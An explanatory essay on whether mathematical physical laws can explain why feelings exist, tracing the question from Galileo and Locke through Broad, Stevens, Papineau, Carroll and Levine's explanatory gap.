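# Can physical science, stated in mathematical laws, explain why any feelings exist?

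## What is being asked, and how the question arose

The mathematical laws of physics predict what bodies do with great accuracy. Some of these bodies also have feelings. People feel pain, smell coffee and see red, and many animals probably have feelings too. Philosophers of mind have long disputed whether such laws could explain why feelings exist. Since the mid-1990s this question has been known as "the hard problem of consciousness", a name given to it by the Australian philosopher David Chalmers. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey of academic philosophers, about 62 per cent of respondents thought the problem was genuine and about 30 per cent thought there was no such problem.

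A burnt hand illustrates the problem. When a cook touches a hot stove, heat flows into the skin and warms the endings of certain nerve fibres. At about 43 °C, protein channels in those endings open, charged atoms rush in, and the fibres fire. The impulses run up the arm to the spinal cord, where they excite other nerve cells. These drive the muscles that bend the elbow, pulling the hand off the stove in a fraction of a second. Other impulses travel from the spinal cord to the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain, and on to several areas of the cortex. The cook swears, holds the hand under cold water and is more careful next time, and the burn also hurts.

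Physiologists can trace everything in this story as a movement or change in some part of a body, except what the last sentence describes, which is the difficult part. The withdrawal does not even need the brain, since people with a severed spinal cord may pull back a foot they cannot feel.

### Feeling, and two questions about it

A feeling, as the term is used here, is any state that there is something it is like to be in. The American philosopher Thomas Nagel popularized the phrase "something it is like" in 1974, when he asked what it is like to be a bat. There is something it is like to be a cook with a burnt hand, and presumably nothing it is like to be the stove. The definition covers far more than pains and emotions. *Consciousness and its Place in Nature* (Chalmers, 2003) includes seeing a vivid green, picturing the Eiffel Tower and thinking that one is late. Philosophers call feeling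 in this sense "phenomenal consciousness", and they call what a particular feeling is like for the person who has it its "phenomenal character". The definition doesn't assume any theory of what feelings are, so people who think pain is just a brain process can accept it, and so can people who think pain belongs to an immaterial soul.

The burn raises two questions that are easy to confuse. The first, about character, is why this activity in the cook's nervous system comes with a searing pain rather than an itch or the taste of lemon. The second, about existence, is why it comes with any feeling at all.

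An answer to one need not answer the other. Suppose neuroscientists had a complete table that matched brain states with feelings, so that they could read off from a pattern of firing that a burn would sear and a bruise would ache. The table would settle a great many questions of character. It would also take for granted that brain states of this sort come with feelings. Or suppose someone found a reason why anything with the organisation of a brain must feel something. That person might still have no idea why damage from heat hurts when a feather tickles. Chalmers marks the difference with two imaginary beings, each a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of a person. An "invert" has feelings, but some of them differ from the original's. A "zombie" has none. In a later essay, Chalmers (2018), in *Zombies and the Explanatory Gap*, he turns the existence question into a short one: why are we not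 zombies? (He does not think that zombies walk among us. Whether the idea of one proves anything is a matter of long dispute.)

Experiments are relevant to both questions. An anaesthetist can compare the brains of people who feel a burn with the brains of people who do not, which helps to show which processes accompany feeling. To ask why those processes accompany feeling is again to ask why any feelings exist.

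Both questions differ from a large family of problems that Chalmers calls "easy". These include how the cook's nervous system tells metal at 60 °C from water at 30 °C, how the burn draws the cook's attention and stops the hand from going back, and how the cook can report that it was the left palm. Each asks how a system performs a function, and answering it means describing the function's causal role and then finding the mechanism that fills it. The problems are easy only in a relative sense, since nobody yet has a full account of how a brain produces even one sentence, but researchers know what an answer would look like. With the hard problem, researchers lack that confidence, because after someone has explained every one of these functions it still seems sensible to ask why performing them feels like anything. Philosophers such as Daniel Dennett reply that the question only seems sensible,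 and that nothing remains to explain.

Ordinary words make this difference easy to miss. "Pain" can mean the system that detects damage and protects the body, or the feeling of hurting. Explaining the protective system is valuable, but a scientist who does so may assume, without noticing, that the feeling has been explained too.

### What the laws have to work with

A description in mathematical laws contains quantities, equations that relate them, and initial conditions. The heat that enters the cook's skin is a small example. The quantity is temperature, T, which has a value at each depth x below the surface and at each time t. If one treats the skin as a uniform slab and ignores the blood, the equation is

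∂T/∂t = α ∂²T/∂x²

In words, the skin at a given depth warms at a rate proportional to how sharply the temperature profile curves there, and the constant α measures how fast heat spreads through skin. To predict what happens to this cook, we also need the starting temperature, say 33 °C throughout the skin, and the conditions at the surface, say a jump to 150 °C on contact. We can then calculate the temperature at every later moment. Similar equations relate the voltage across a nerve fibre's membrane to the currents that pass through it, and the fundamental equations of physics govern the particles and fields that make up skin and nerve. The predictions of quantum mechanics are often probabilities, but these are quantities too.

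The question is whether mathematical laws alone can explain feeling. "Alone" means that the explanation may use only the quantities, the equations, the initial conditions and whatever follows from them by reasoning. An extra rule, such as "when these cells fire in this pattern, it hurts", is allowed only if it follows from the rest. Simply assuming such a rule would make explaining pain trivial. The dispute is over whether anyone could get from voltages to pain without assuming it.

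The dispute draws on two broad views of what feelings are. Physicalism, also called materialism, is the view that everything, including feelings, is physical or follows necessarily from the physical facts. Dualism is the view that feelings are something over and above the physical, even if the laws of nature tie them tightly to brains. Chalmers illustrates the difference by imagining God creating the world. If physicalism is true, God had only to create and arrange the atoms and fields, and cells, tables and toothaches would follow. If it is false, God had to do something more for feelings to exist.

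Neither physicalism nor dualism by itself settles whether physics can explain why feelings exist. A physicalist can believe that the cook's pain is a brain process and still concede that no one can see why that process should hurt. A dualist can agree that physics predicts every movement of the cook's arm.

### From Galileo to Russell

The question first required a science that described bodies in mathematics. In a well-known passage of *The Assayer* (1623), Galileo Galilei describes the universe as a book written in the language of mathematics, with triangles, circles and other figures as its letters. Near the end of the same work he asks what heat is. He writes that he cannot think of a body without thinking of its shape, size, place, number, and motion or rest, but that he can think of it without colour or taste. He concludes that tastes, odours and colours are "mere names" as far as the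 object is concerned, and that they would vanish if the living creature were taken away. He gives the example of a feather drawn across the upper lip, which moves and touches just as it would on a statue, while the tickle belongs to the person.

Galileo's main example is heat. Fire, he proposes, is a multitude of minute particles with certain shapes and speeds. They prick and penetrate the body, and we call the resulting sensations heat, burning and scalding. This is an early version of the modern account of heat as motion. He reached it by leaving in the fire only what mathematics could describe and placing the rest in the person who feels it. He did not say how contact with particles produces a sensation. Nor did he clearly place sensations in anything immaterial. Stillman Drake's English translation locates them in "the consciousness", but the Italian has *corpo sensitivo*, the body that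 senses.

Two generations later, John Locke found the connection between particles and sensations arbitrary. He worked within the corpuscular hypothesis, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Locke's Philosophy of Science* defines as the view that observable bodies consist of material particles that act on one another mainly or only by impact. In *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690), he supposes that particles too small to see, differing in shape, bulk and motion, strike our organs and produce in us the blue colour and sweet scent of a violet. The blue does not resemble the motions, but Locke answers that God could "annex" the one to the other, just as God annexed pain to a piece of steel cutting flesh, which does not resemble pain either. Nothing in the particles' shapes and speeds makes blue a more fitting result than yellow, and Locke eventually said outright that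 we cannot conceive how any size, figure or motion could produce a colour, a taste or a sound.

Locke did have a view about what some feelings are for. In an earlier chapter of the *Essay*, he argues that if no delight accompanied our sensations and thoughts, we would have no reason to prefer one action to another and would drift through life in a lazy dream. This gives a creator a reason to attach pleasure to things, but it does not explain how particles could produce pleasure.

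A reader of Locke could reply that the connection between matter and feeling may exist in machinery too small to see. Leibniz answered this in *Monadology*, a short essay of 1714. He imagines a machine that thinks, feels and perceives, enlarged in proportion until a visitor can walk into it as into a mill. The visitor would find parts pushing on one another and never anything that explained a perception.

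People now usually retell Leibniz's mill as a parable about feeling, but his own point was somewhat different. By "perception" he meant a state in which one simple thing represents many, and he insisted that a creature can perceive without being conscious of it. *Leibniz's Mill Argument Against Mechanical Materialism Revisited* compares several readings of the passage. On Stewart Duncan's reading, Leibniz appeals to the intuition that no one can conceive how mechanical parts would combine into a thinking thing. For the *Monadology*, the article leans toward a different reading, on which perception requires a true unity, a machine is always a heap of parts, and so no machine perceives. If that reading is right, modern writers who use the mill leave out Leibniz's argument.

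The picture also needs an argument for why perception should differ from digestion. A visitor to an enlarged stomach would see only molecules colliding, yet could work out with patience that digestion was going on. In a 1702 reply to the French philosopher Pierre Bayle, which the article quotes, Leibniz wrote that failing to conceive of a thing proves nothing against it unless one can show where the thing conflicts with reason.

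The Berlin physiologist Emil du Bois-Reymond, who had spent his career on the electricity of nerves and muscles and accepted mechanical explanation, answered the stomach objection directly. In *Limits of our Knowledge of Nature* (1872), a lecture to German scientists and physicians, he first supposes that one vast system of differential equations gives the place, direction and speed of every atom at every instant. He says we have "astronomical knowledge" of a body when we know its parts so well that we can calculate their past and future positions, as we do for the planets. With such knowledge of a muscle or a gland, he says, we would understand contraction and secretion as well as we understand the planets' orbits, and would lack only knowledge of what matter and force themselves are.

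With the same astronomical knowledge of a brain, we would understand its reflexes, its growth, and how it keeps the lungs going. We could say which "molecular storm" goes with the raging pain of an injured facial nerve. Du Bois-Reymond concedes that we could match every brain state with its feeling, but holds that the feelings would remain as unintelligible as before. He finds no conceivable connection between certain movements of certain atoms and the fact that I feel pain, or smell a rose. His clearest example is sleep. Someone with astronomical knowledge could fully understand a dreamless sleeper, but the sleeper would become incomprehensible again when the first faint image of a dream appeared. The dream introduces feeling where there was none, so the example separates the question of why any feeling exists from the question of why a feeling has the character it does.

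Du Bois-Reymond also argues from the conservation of energy. Each mechanical cause passes completely into its mechanical effect, so nothing is left over to produce a sensation. This is a good argument against the view that the brain produces pain as the liver produces bile, but not against the view that pain is itself some of the brain's motion. He still thought that a person's atoms determine their mental life. If someone assembled a second Caesar, atom for atom, as he stood at the Rubicon, the copy would at first have the same sensations, ambitions and memories, although even the mind that built him could not understand why. Du Bois-Reymond denied that anyone would ever explain this, and his lecture ends with the word "Ignorabimus", "we will not know". German scientists and philosophers argued over that verdict for decades.

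Du Bois-Reymond named a second thing that we would never know, the nature of matter and force, and he wondered whether the two riddles were one. He called that the simplest hypothesis but thought it pointless to pursue. By the middle of the twentieth century physicists had given up his picture of atoms under central forces, but the riddle about matter had grown sharper. Russell (1959), in *My Philosophical Development*, observes that physics supplies "certain equations" for abstract properties of changes, but that "physics is silent" on what it is that changes. He holds that we know what events are like in themselves only when they happen to us, and that events elsewhere may be just like those or wholly unlike them. If Russell is right, a physicist who finds no pain in the equations for the cook's nerves has not yet learned that pain is absent from whatever the equations describe.

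## What laws that predict and control can explain

We can calculate how a charged atom will move through a channel in the cook's nerve fibre without knowing what electric charge is in itself. Physicalists draw much of their confidence from calculations like this, while their opponents think the calculations don't address why feelings exist. The two sides often misunderstand each other because "explaining" can mean several things. It can mean predicting an event, bringing it about or preventing it, deducing it from a law, or understanding why it happens, and someone who can do one of these may not be able to do the others.

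Babylonian astronomers could predict eclipses of the moon because they had noticed that eclipses repeat after 223 lunar months, about eighteen years. The surviving tablets contain no evidence that they knew the Earth's shadow causes these eclipses. People can also control something before they understand how it works. In 1846 a Boston dentist, William Morton, gave ether to a patient having a tumour cut from his neck. Surgeons have been able to prevent pain ever since, but pharmacologists still disagree about how anaesthetics work.

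Deduction from a law asks for more. In 1948 the philosophers Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim set out the deductive-nomological model of explanation (*nomos* is Greek for law). To explain an event, on this model, is to deduce a description of it from true premises that include at least one law, usually together with some facts about the particular case. The heat equation fits the model well. If the cook's skin starts at 33 °C and its surface jumps to 150 °C, the equation has the solution

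T(x, t) = 150 − 117 erf(x / 2√(αt))

where erf is a standard function that climbs from 0 towards 1. For skin, α is roughly 0.1 square millimetres per second. Nerve endings a tenth of a millimetre down therefore reach 43 °C, the temperature at which their channels open, about 17 thousandths of a second after contact. Hempel thought that an argument like this predicts the event if we have it beforehand and explains the event if we have it afterwards.

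Other philosophers soon found deductions of the right form that nobody would accept as explanations. We can deduce the length of a flagpole's shadow from the height of the pole and the angle of the sun, and this explains why the shadow is that long. We can also deduce the height of the pole from the length of the shadow and the angle of the sun, but the pole isn't that tall because of its shadow.

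Laws can let us predict and control a thing without showing why it had to turn out as it did. In *Mechanism and Its Alternatives* (1925), the philosopher C. D. Broad gives the example of a clock. A man who has never seen a clock could predict exactly how one behaves if he knew its construction and had learned the general rules about springs and rigid bodies from other things. Once he had worked it out, it would make no sense for him to wonder why the hands go round. People who doubt that physics can explain feeling usually mean that it cannot explain pain in this way.

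### The archangel and the smell of ammonia

Broad wanted to know how much of the world works like a clock. He described an ideal he called "Pure Mechanism", in which there is one kind of particle and the only basic change is change of position. One law fixes how any two particles affect each other, and one rule fixes how these effects add up in larger groups. Newton's gravitating particles come close to this ideal. If it held everywhere, one could in theory deduce the behaviour of anything from the arrangement of its particles.

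"In theory" needs a definition, since the mathematics is too hard for any human being. Broad therefore imagined a "mathematical archangel", who can do any calculation and sees the structure of atoms as easily as we see haystacks. He then took some facts about ammonia from a chemistry book. Nitrogen and hydrogen combine to form it when an electric discharge passes through a mixture of them. It has three atoms of hydrogen to one of nitrogen, and is a gas that dissolves readily in water and has a pungent smell.

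If chemistry is mechanistic, Broad says, the archangel could deduce all of this except the smell. He could work out that ammonia would cause certain changes in the lining of the nose, in the olfactory nerves, and so on. He could not know that a smell would accompany these changes, or that it would be the peculiar smell of ammonia, unless someone told him or he smelled it for himself. So, on Broad's view, the archangel could not deduce the answer to either question raised by the cook's burn, about the existence of the feeling or about its character.

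Broad thought that a certain microscopic structure might always produce a certain smell by a law, but one of a different sort from the laws that relate the motions of particles. He called such laws "trans-physical" and thought we would need at least one for each irreducible kind of sensible quality. People can discover such laws only by observing the qualities themselves. In *The Mind and its Place in Nature* (1925), which contains the chapter, he calls mechanism "a magnificent ideal" and says that it cannot be the whole truth without such laws.

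Broad, writing just before quantum mechanics, thought that the properties of silver chloride might also be impossible to deduce from those of silver and chlorine. In 1927 Walter Heitler and Fritz London used the new theory to calculate how two hydrogen atoms bond, and chemists have since computed the properties of many compounds from the physics of their parts. A physicalist can reasonably say that smell will also turn out to be deducible from physics.

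But Broad had treated chemistry differently from smells and colours. He left it to the evidence whether chemical properties could be deduced, because they are ways of behaving and he saw nothing impossible in deducing behaviour from other behaviour. He claimed to have settled the matter for smells and colours. He thought that calling something red does not say how it behaves towards anything else, so deducing its behaviour could never show that it is red. Later successes in deducing behaviour do not weaken that argument, but it assumes that a felt quality is not itself a way of behaving or functioning, which many physicalists deny. Broad was also not entirely reliable about what is irreducible, since he listed a temperature of 57 °C alongside a shade of red.

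### A law about feelings

Laws of roughly the kind that Broad described already exist, with numbers in them. Psychologists have tried since the nineteenth century to connect the strength of a stimulus with the strength of the sensation it causes. S. S. Stevens, a Harvard psychologist, published the best-known modern version in 1957:

S = k Iⁿ

In Stevens's power law, S = kIⁿ, S is the sensation's strength, I is the stimulus's intensity in physical units, k is a constant that depends on the choice of units, and the exponent n depends on the kind of stimulus. To find n for brightness, an experimenter might show people a light, tell them to call its brightness 10, and ask them to number other lights in proportion. Stevens averaged the numbers from many people and fitted a curve. Taking logarithms turns the law into a straight line, log S = log k + n log I, whose slope is n.

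If the intensity doubles, the sensation grows by a factor of k(2I)ⁿ / kIⁿ = 2ⁿ, whatever the units or starting intensity. The following are some of Stevens's exponents. Appalachian State University's *Representative Exponents Stevens' Power Law* also lists several of them.

| What the experimenter varies | Exponent n | Effect on the sensation of doubling it |
|---|---|---|
| Electric current through the fingers | 3.5 | × 11.31 |
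| Weight lifted | 1.45 | × 2.73 |
| Radiant heat on the skin, rated for pain | 1.0 | × 2.00 |
| Pressure of a 3,000 Hz sound | 0.67 | × 1.59 |
| Luminance of a medium-sized light in the dark | 0.33 | × 1.26 |

An electric current only 22 per cent stronger should feel twice as strong. A light would need about eight times the luminance to look twice as bright.

The law also predicts results that Stevens did not use to fit it. In one kind of experiment, people adjust a light until it seems as intense as a sound, so they never have to give a number. Loudness grows as the 0.67 power of sound pressure and brightness as the 0.33 power of luminance, so the luminance people choose should rise as about the square of the sound pressure, or about fourfold when the pressure doubles. Stevens and his colleagues ran many such experiments, and the results were close to the predictions.

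It is still a rough law. Averaging hides large differences between people, and the exponent for brightness changes from 0.33 to 1 when the light is a point flashed briefly. Later experimenters found that people do not use numbers as literally as Stevens assumed. If they call sound B twice as loud as sound A, and sound C three times as loud as B, they do not reliably call C six times as loud as A.

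If the law were perfect, though, we could construct a deduction of the form that Hempel and Oppenheim wanted: brightness follows the law with an exponent of 0.33, someone has just doubled the luminance of this light, and therefore the light looks 1.26 times as bright. A lighting designer could use this prediction about a feeling to control one, but it would not help explain why the light looks like anything at all.

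Stevens's power law cannot explain why feelings exist, because it describes feelings only if we already assume that people have them. Stevens collected ratings, which are behaviour. If S stands for the number a person gives, the law describes behaviour and would be just as true of a zombie that behaved the same way but felt nothing. If S stands for the strength of a feeling, we have assumed that the people giving the numbers feel something and that the numbers reflect it. The equation cannot justify that assumption. Digital cameras commonly apply a power law with an exponent of about 0.45 when they store the brightness of a scene, and nobody takes this as evidence that cameras have visual experiences.

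### The causal argument

So physicalists should not claim that predicting feelings is enough to explain them. The success of physics supports a much better argument, which the British philosopher David Papineau sets out in *Thinking about Consciousness* (2002) and presents as the best argument for physicalism. It has three premises.

1. Feelings have physical effects.
2. Every physical effect has a full cause in earlier physical events.
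3. The physical effects of feelings do not always have two separate full causes.

Therefore feelings are physical.

The cook holds the burnt hand under the tap because it hurts, so the feeling has a physical effect. The movement also has a full physical cause, in the muscles, the nerves and earlier events in the brain. If the pain is something over and above all the physical events, the movement had two full causes, like the death of a man whom two marksmen shoot through the heart at the same instant. That may happen occasionally, but it is hard to believe that it happens whenever anyone acts on a feeling. It is simpler to suppose that the pain is one of the physical causes.

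Papineau admits that a determined opponent can reject any of the premises, but he thinks that doing so leads to beliefs that the evidence makes implausible. The premise about physical causes is the one for which physics provides the evidence. Philosophers call it the causal completeness, or causal closure, of physics. (Where quantum events are random, the premise should say that earlier physical events fix the probabilities.)

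Nobody has established this premise by tracing every cause of an arm movement through a living brain. The philosopher of physics Tim Maudlin (2025), in *Actual Physics, Observation, and Quantum Theory*, points out that no physicist has derived what happens inside a human skull from the axioms of a theory. The evidence has to be indirect, so physicists test their laws on simpler systems and argue that the same laws hold in brains.

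### Why known physics seems to cover brains

The physicist Sean Carroll makes this argument in detail in *Consciousness and the Laws of Physics*. He relies on the Core Theory, which combines the standard theory of particles and forces with Einstein's theory of gravity for places where gravity is weak. The theory leaves out dark matter and the Big Bang, but physicists know under which conditions they can trust it, and brains easily meet those conditions. Gravity must be weak, which rules out places near a black hole, and interacting particles must exchange less energy than some limit. Experiments have confirmed the theory up to about 10¹¹ electronvolts, and the chemical reactions in a body involve less than 10². For the energy in a brain to be too high for the theory, physicists would have to have overestimated the limit by a factor of more than a billion.

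Carroll argues that no undiscovered particle or force carries the mind's influence, because anything that interacted strongly enough with ordinary matter to affect a brain would have turned up in experiments long ago. Giving familiar particles mental properties also raises a problem. When physicists calculate how electrons scatter, they add up contributions from every state that an electron can be in. Electrons have two spin states. If an electron could also be "happy" or "sad", the sums would change and no longer agree with measurements. If all electrons were happy, the sums would stay the same, but the happiness would make no difference to anything.

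A brain has about 10²⁷ particles, while physicists usually collide only a few at a time. Carroll concedes that collider experiments do not strictly rule out a law that takes effect only in very complex systems, such as brains. But such a law would conflict with a basic principle of the theory, that what a field does at a point depends only on the fields at that point. Being in a brain rather than a rock can affect an electron only through the fields where the electron is. Particles in a brain are also sparse by the standards of particle physics. If we divide a brain into cubes as wide as the electron's Compton wavelength, a standard length in the theory, there is less than one particle for every 100,000 cubes.

 

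### Change the physics or do nothing

In a companion essay, *The Zombie Argument for Physicalism (Contra Panpsychism)*, Carroll argues that anyone who thinks feelings are something extra must choose whether their theory of consciousness changes how the Core Theory describes the motion of matter. Anyone who wants to change the Core Theory should write down the new equations and say, for example, what happens to the conservation of energy.

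A person who adds non-physical feelings but leaves the equations alone can't use those feelings to explain why anyone talks about them. When the cook says "that hurts", the sound comes from movements of the lips, tongue and vocal cords, which the equations already cover. Carroll compares a purely physical world with one that has an added mental side but obeys the same equations. The cooks in both worlds say "that hurts" for the same physical reasons, and philosophers in both worlds write the same books about feelings. Carroll concludes that, if zombies are conceivable, our introspective reports are no evidence that feelings are non-physical.

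The philosopher Philip Goff, who thinks that consciousness underlies all matter, replied that consciousness could still help explain what happens in its own world, since that world consists of it. Carroll answers that a wooden table and an iron table hold up a coffee cup equally well, so the iron does not help us understand why the cup stays where it is. Carroll is right about the cup, but Goff also wants to know what the table is made of, and we cannot learn that from the fact that the cup stays up.

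### What each way out costs

One way out is interaction, the view that feelings are non-physical but affect matter. Chalmers thinks philosophers have dismissed it too quickly. In textbook quantum mechanics, a system evolves smoothly until someone measures it, then jumps at random to one definite outcome. Physicists disagree about what counts as a measurement. Chalmers suggests conscious observation might trigger the jump, which would give feelings a role in physics.

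Carroll replies that several versions of quantum mechanics have no special role for observers. Chalmers himself acknowledges another difficulty, which is that quantum theory fixes the probabilities of the outcomes. If the cook's pain is to make the movement towards the tap more likely, it seems that the pain must alter those probabilities, and then the interactionist has to change the theory after all. In the changed theory that Carroll writes down, the probability of an outcome would depend on some mental quantity M as well as on the quantum state. He does not think this impossible, but nobody has said what M is or how it changes over time.

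Discovering that feelings affect how matter moves would not make their existence any easier to understand. In *Why physics should care about the mind*, the philosopher Jenann Ismael (2022) argues that as soon as consciousness makes an observable difference to how things move, physicists can detect it by that difference, and it becomes physical as far as physics is concerned. Pain, for example, would then be one more quantity in the equations. We would know what it does to the chemistry of nerve cells, but we could still ask why it hurts.

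Another response, called epiphenomenalism, is to accept that physics is causally complete and deny that feelings have any physical effects. The cook's pain would then accompany the brain events that move the arm but not help to move it. Chalmers points out that things would look the same to us if this view were true, absurd as it sounds. Pain would still regularly come before certain actions, and we would naturally take it for their cause.

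A more serious objection is that if pain has no effect on the brain, it is hard to see how the cook can know about it. Chalmers replies that a belief about one's present pain may contain the pain itself, so the pain does not need to cause the belief. That may explain how the cook can know about the pain, but the cook would still say the same words without it.

William James, the American psychologist and philosopher, raised a different objection in 1879. On the whole, what harms us feels bad and what helps us feels good. Natural selection could explain this if feelings had effects, because animals that enjoyed being burned would tend to die sooner. But selection cannot act on feelings that have no effects, and James remarks in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890) that burning might then just as well have felt delightful and breathing agonizing. The physicist Adrian Kent restates the point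 in *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures* (2026), arguing that feelings without effects would be "implausibly fine-tuned".

Chalmers answers the related objection that feelings without effects could not have evolved. He argues that evolution selects brains, and that feelings come with them because basic laws tie feelings to brains. But this shows only why feelings would come with brains, and James asked why the feelings suit the animal. An epiphenomenalist could add that a single simple law attaches unpleasant feelings to whatever brain states drive an animal away from things. That would replace a vast number of coincidences with one, because it would still be a coincidence that the law attaches unpleasant feelings to those states rather than pleasant ones.

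Kent accepts James's objection and puts the probability of new physical laws connected with consciousness at 0.2. He admits that known physics describes living creatures very well, so any new effect would have to be subtle, and that he is still struggling to sketch a model in which feelings have effects and it makes sense that they fit our needs.

The remaining option, which Papineau recommends, is to say that the pain is a brain process. The pain then has whatever effects the process has. It can make the cook go to the tap and say "that hurts", and it can affect survival, all without any change to physics. James's objection loses most of its force, because selection can act on a brain process. But we must then accept an identity that nobody can deduce, and whether that is reasonable is a large, separate dispute. The causal argument gives us a reason to accept the identity, but not the kind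 of understanding that Broad's man has of the clock.

### Predicting behaviour and explaining experience

Maudlin has recently given a strong version of the opposing reply. He discusses Laplace's demon, an imaginary mind that has du Bois-Reymond's "astronomical knowledge" of the whole universe. The eighteenth-century scholar Rudjer Bošković had earlier described a similar mind and said that it could predict "all the phenomena". Maudlin calls it "uncontestable" that, if "phenomena" means conscious experiences, no one could derive them from Newton's postulates by pure mathematics.

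On Maudlin's account, physicists test theories by deriving the motions of things like cannonballs and comparing the results with what observers report about them. They don't derive experiences and check whether people have them, because anyone can check where a cannonball lands, but only the person having an experience can check what it is like. So the successes that make causal completeness (the claim that every physical event has a sufficient physical cause) so credible are successes in predicting how things move. They give us good reason to expect that physics can account for everything a person does and says. Philosophers disagree about whether this would also explain the person's feelings, since some think a feeling is nothing more than the performance of certain functions.

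Carroll writes that he has no good ideas about how consciousness works, and that his aim was to show what a non-physicalist has to give up. He thinks descriptions of particles and descriptions of feelings are two ways of talking about the same situation, connected by a map on which certain arrangements of particles correspond to someone's seeing red. Broad's archangel could work out such a map for tables, since a table is a matter of which particles hold together and what they hold up. Carroll grants that nobody can yet say what the map is for seeing red. Broad would have said that the archangel could never work it out from the particles alone, and would have to learn it as he learned the smell of ammonia.

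## Why heat seems fully explained and pain does not

Galileo guessed that heat was the motion of minute particles, and nineteenth-century physicists showed that he was roughly right. Many physicalists hope to say something similar about pain. Their stock example is "pain is the firing of C-fibres". C-fibres are thin nerve fibres that carry some pain signals to the spinal cord. Their firing cannot fully account for pain, so philosophers use the phrase as a stand-in for whatever process neuroscientists eventually find. Although "heat is the motion of molecules" seems to be the same kind of claim, most people feel that it explains what heat is, while the claim about pain leaves them wondering why the fibres hurt. The philosopher Joseph Levine argued in *Materialism and Qualia* (1983) that this difference is real and called it the explanatory gap.

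### Imagining heat without molecules

Levine begins with an argument from Saul Kripke's 1970 lectures. Kripke held that words such as "heat" and "pain" refer to the same thing in every possible situation we use them to describe. If heat is the motion of molecules, no possible situation contains heat without moving molecules, just as none contains Mark Twain without Samuel Clemens. An identity like this is necessarily true if it is true at all, even though people needed observations to discover it.

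Both identities seem as if they could have been false. We can easily imagine that heat had turned out to be a weightless fluid, as many eighteenth-century chemists believed, or that a creature without C-fibres feels pain. Kripke thought he could explain away this appearance in the case of heat. He argued that we are really imagining something else that makes us feel warm, drives up the mercury in thermometers and makes gases rise. Such a thing could exist, but it would not be heat.

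The same explanation does not work for pain, because anything that feels like pain is pain. Someone who imagines pain without C-fibres firing has therefore imagined pain itself, not just something like it. Kripke took this as a strong reason to deny that pain is the firing of C-fibres.

Levine thinks Kripke went too far. We can imagine pain without C-fibres, but this shows only that nothing we know rules it out, and it may still be impossible. A materialist can therefore insist that pain is the firing of C-fibres and that no creature could feel pain without them. Levine accepts that his own argument does not show that materialism is false. But he thinks materialists should be bothered by an intuition that persists for pain and disappears for heat, and he wants to know where it comes from.

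### What we knew about heat beforehand

People knew that heat melts wax, boils water and makes mercury expand long before anyone knew what heat was. Physicists can now explain each of these effects. In a hot room, for example, fast air molecules strike the glass of a thermometer and make its atoms vibrate harder. The vibration spreads to the mercury, whose atoms push one another further apart, and the column rises. Levine claims that effects like these make up our whole idea of heat, apart from how it feels, so once physicists have explained them there is nothing more to understand.

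Pain has a causal role too, and Levine agrees that physiologists explain an important part of what pain is when they trace how a burnt finger makes us pull our hand away. But our idea of pain also includes how it feels, and nothing about the firing of C-fibres explains why it goes with that feeling rather than another.

He gives a parallel example from vision. Let R be the complete physical account of what happens when someone looks at a ripe McIntosh apple, and G the account for a ripe cucumber. R and G explain how people tell the apple from the cucumber, but not why the apple looks the way it does, since it seems just as easy to imagine G going with the apple's look and R with the cucumber's.

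The motion of molecules does not explain why a bath feels warm. Levine replies that this is the same problem that pain raises, because the feeling of warmth is a state of the bather. That is fair, but it means physicists can explain heat completely only by moving the feeling of warmth from the object to the person, as Galileo did with the tickle. They cannot do this with pain, because pain is already in the person.

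### Functional states and the nation of China

In 1983 the most popular form of materialism was functionalism, which identifies pain with a functional state, one defined by its causes, its effects and its interactions with other mental states. Many different physical systems can be in the same functional state, much as one program can run on different machines. So functionalists can easily explain why we can imagine pain without C-fibres, since on their view such pain is possible.

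Levine answers that functionalism faces the same difficulty. Functionalists say that to be in pain is to be in a state that satisfies F, the complete functional description of pain. The philosopher Ned Block had asked readers to imagine the entire nation of China organized so that it satisfied F. It seems at least possible that the nation itself, as opposed to its people, would feel no pain. Even if the nation did feel pain, we could still ask why a state with that functional role should feel the way pain does.

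Some functionalists had responded to examples like Block's with a compromise, in which the right functional organization is enough to make a creature conscious and its physical make-up determines what its feelings are like. As Levine points out, the claim about what feelings are like again identifies a kind of feeling with a kind of physical state, so Kripke's argument applies to it. Block's nation of China example is still an objection to the claim that functional organization is enough for consciousness.

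### Why not accept a brute fact?

Every explanation relies on something it doesn't explain. By Newton's law, two masses M and m at a distance r attract each other with a force GMm/r². Dividing by m gives the acceleration of a falling body, GM/r², which is about 9.8 metres per second squared at the Earth's surface. This acceleration doesn't depend on the body's own mass, which is why a heavy stone and a light one fall together. Physicists measure the gravitational constant G and have not derived it from anything more basic, yet we accept this explanation of falling stones. So perhaps we should also accept it as a brute fact that the firing of C-fibres hurts.

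Levine accepts the gravitational constant G as a brute fact, but thinks a brute fact about pain would be odd. G applies to any two masses. As far as we can tell, only highly organized systems have feelings, and it would be strange if a basic fact of nature appeared only once matter had formed something like a nervous system. Materialism, as he understands it, implies that anything physics does not describe directly has a physical mechanism that makes its occurrence intelligible. A materialist can therefore accept brute facts in physics but should not accept them in psychology.

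This is a good argument against materialists who want to treat the link between brains and feelings as basic. It is much weaker against dualists, who already believe in basic laws about brains and feelings, though they still have to answer Carroll's objection to laws that take effect only in very complex systems. Levine also admits he has no theory of what makes something intelligible, so he cannot fully answer the question about G.

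Levine argues that the gap is also worth taking seriously because it would explain the intuition Kripke relied on. He observes that when the connection between two things seems as arbitrary as the one between sensations and particles seemed to Locke, we can always imagine one without the other. We cannot imagine heat without moving molecules, once we are careful about what we are imagining, because the motion accounts for everything we wanted to know about heat.

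### Aliens with D-valves

An unwelcome consequence of the gap is that, even if pain is some physical state, we may be unable to tell whether creatures built differently from us feel it. Suppose we meet aliens with hydraulic nervous systems. When something injures them, valves that Levine calls "D-valves" open inside them, and they pull away, complain and avoid the thing in future, just as we do.

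If pain is the firing of C-fibres, aliens with open D-valves instead of firing C-fibres are not in pain, but they are if pain is the state of having either firing C-fibres or open D-valves. Everything we have observed in humans fits both hypotheses, because humans have no D-valves. Watching the aliens will not tell us which is true either, because both hypotheses predict the same behaviour, including what the aliens say about their pain.

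If we could identify a property of C-fibre firing that explained why it hurts, we could check whether the opening of D-valves had it too. Without such an explanation, we do not know which similarities matter. Levine concludes that even if pain is identical to some physical state, we cannot find out exactly which one.

The philosopher Sydney Shoemaker proposed a rule for such cases, which is to identify a feeling with whatever physical state produces its effects. In humans, only the C-fibres produce those effects, so the rule excludes the either-or state. Levine replies that this assumes that what a state does determines how it feels, which is the point in dispute.

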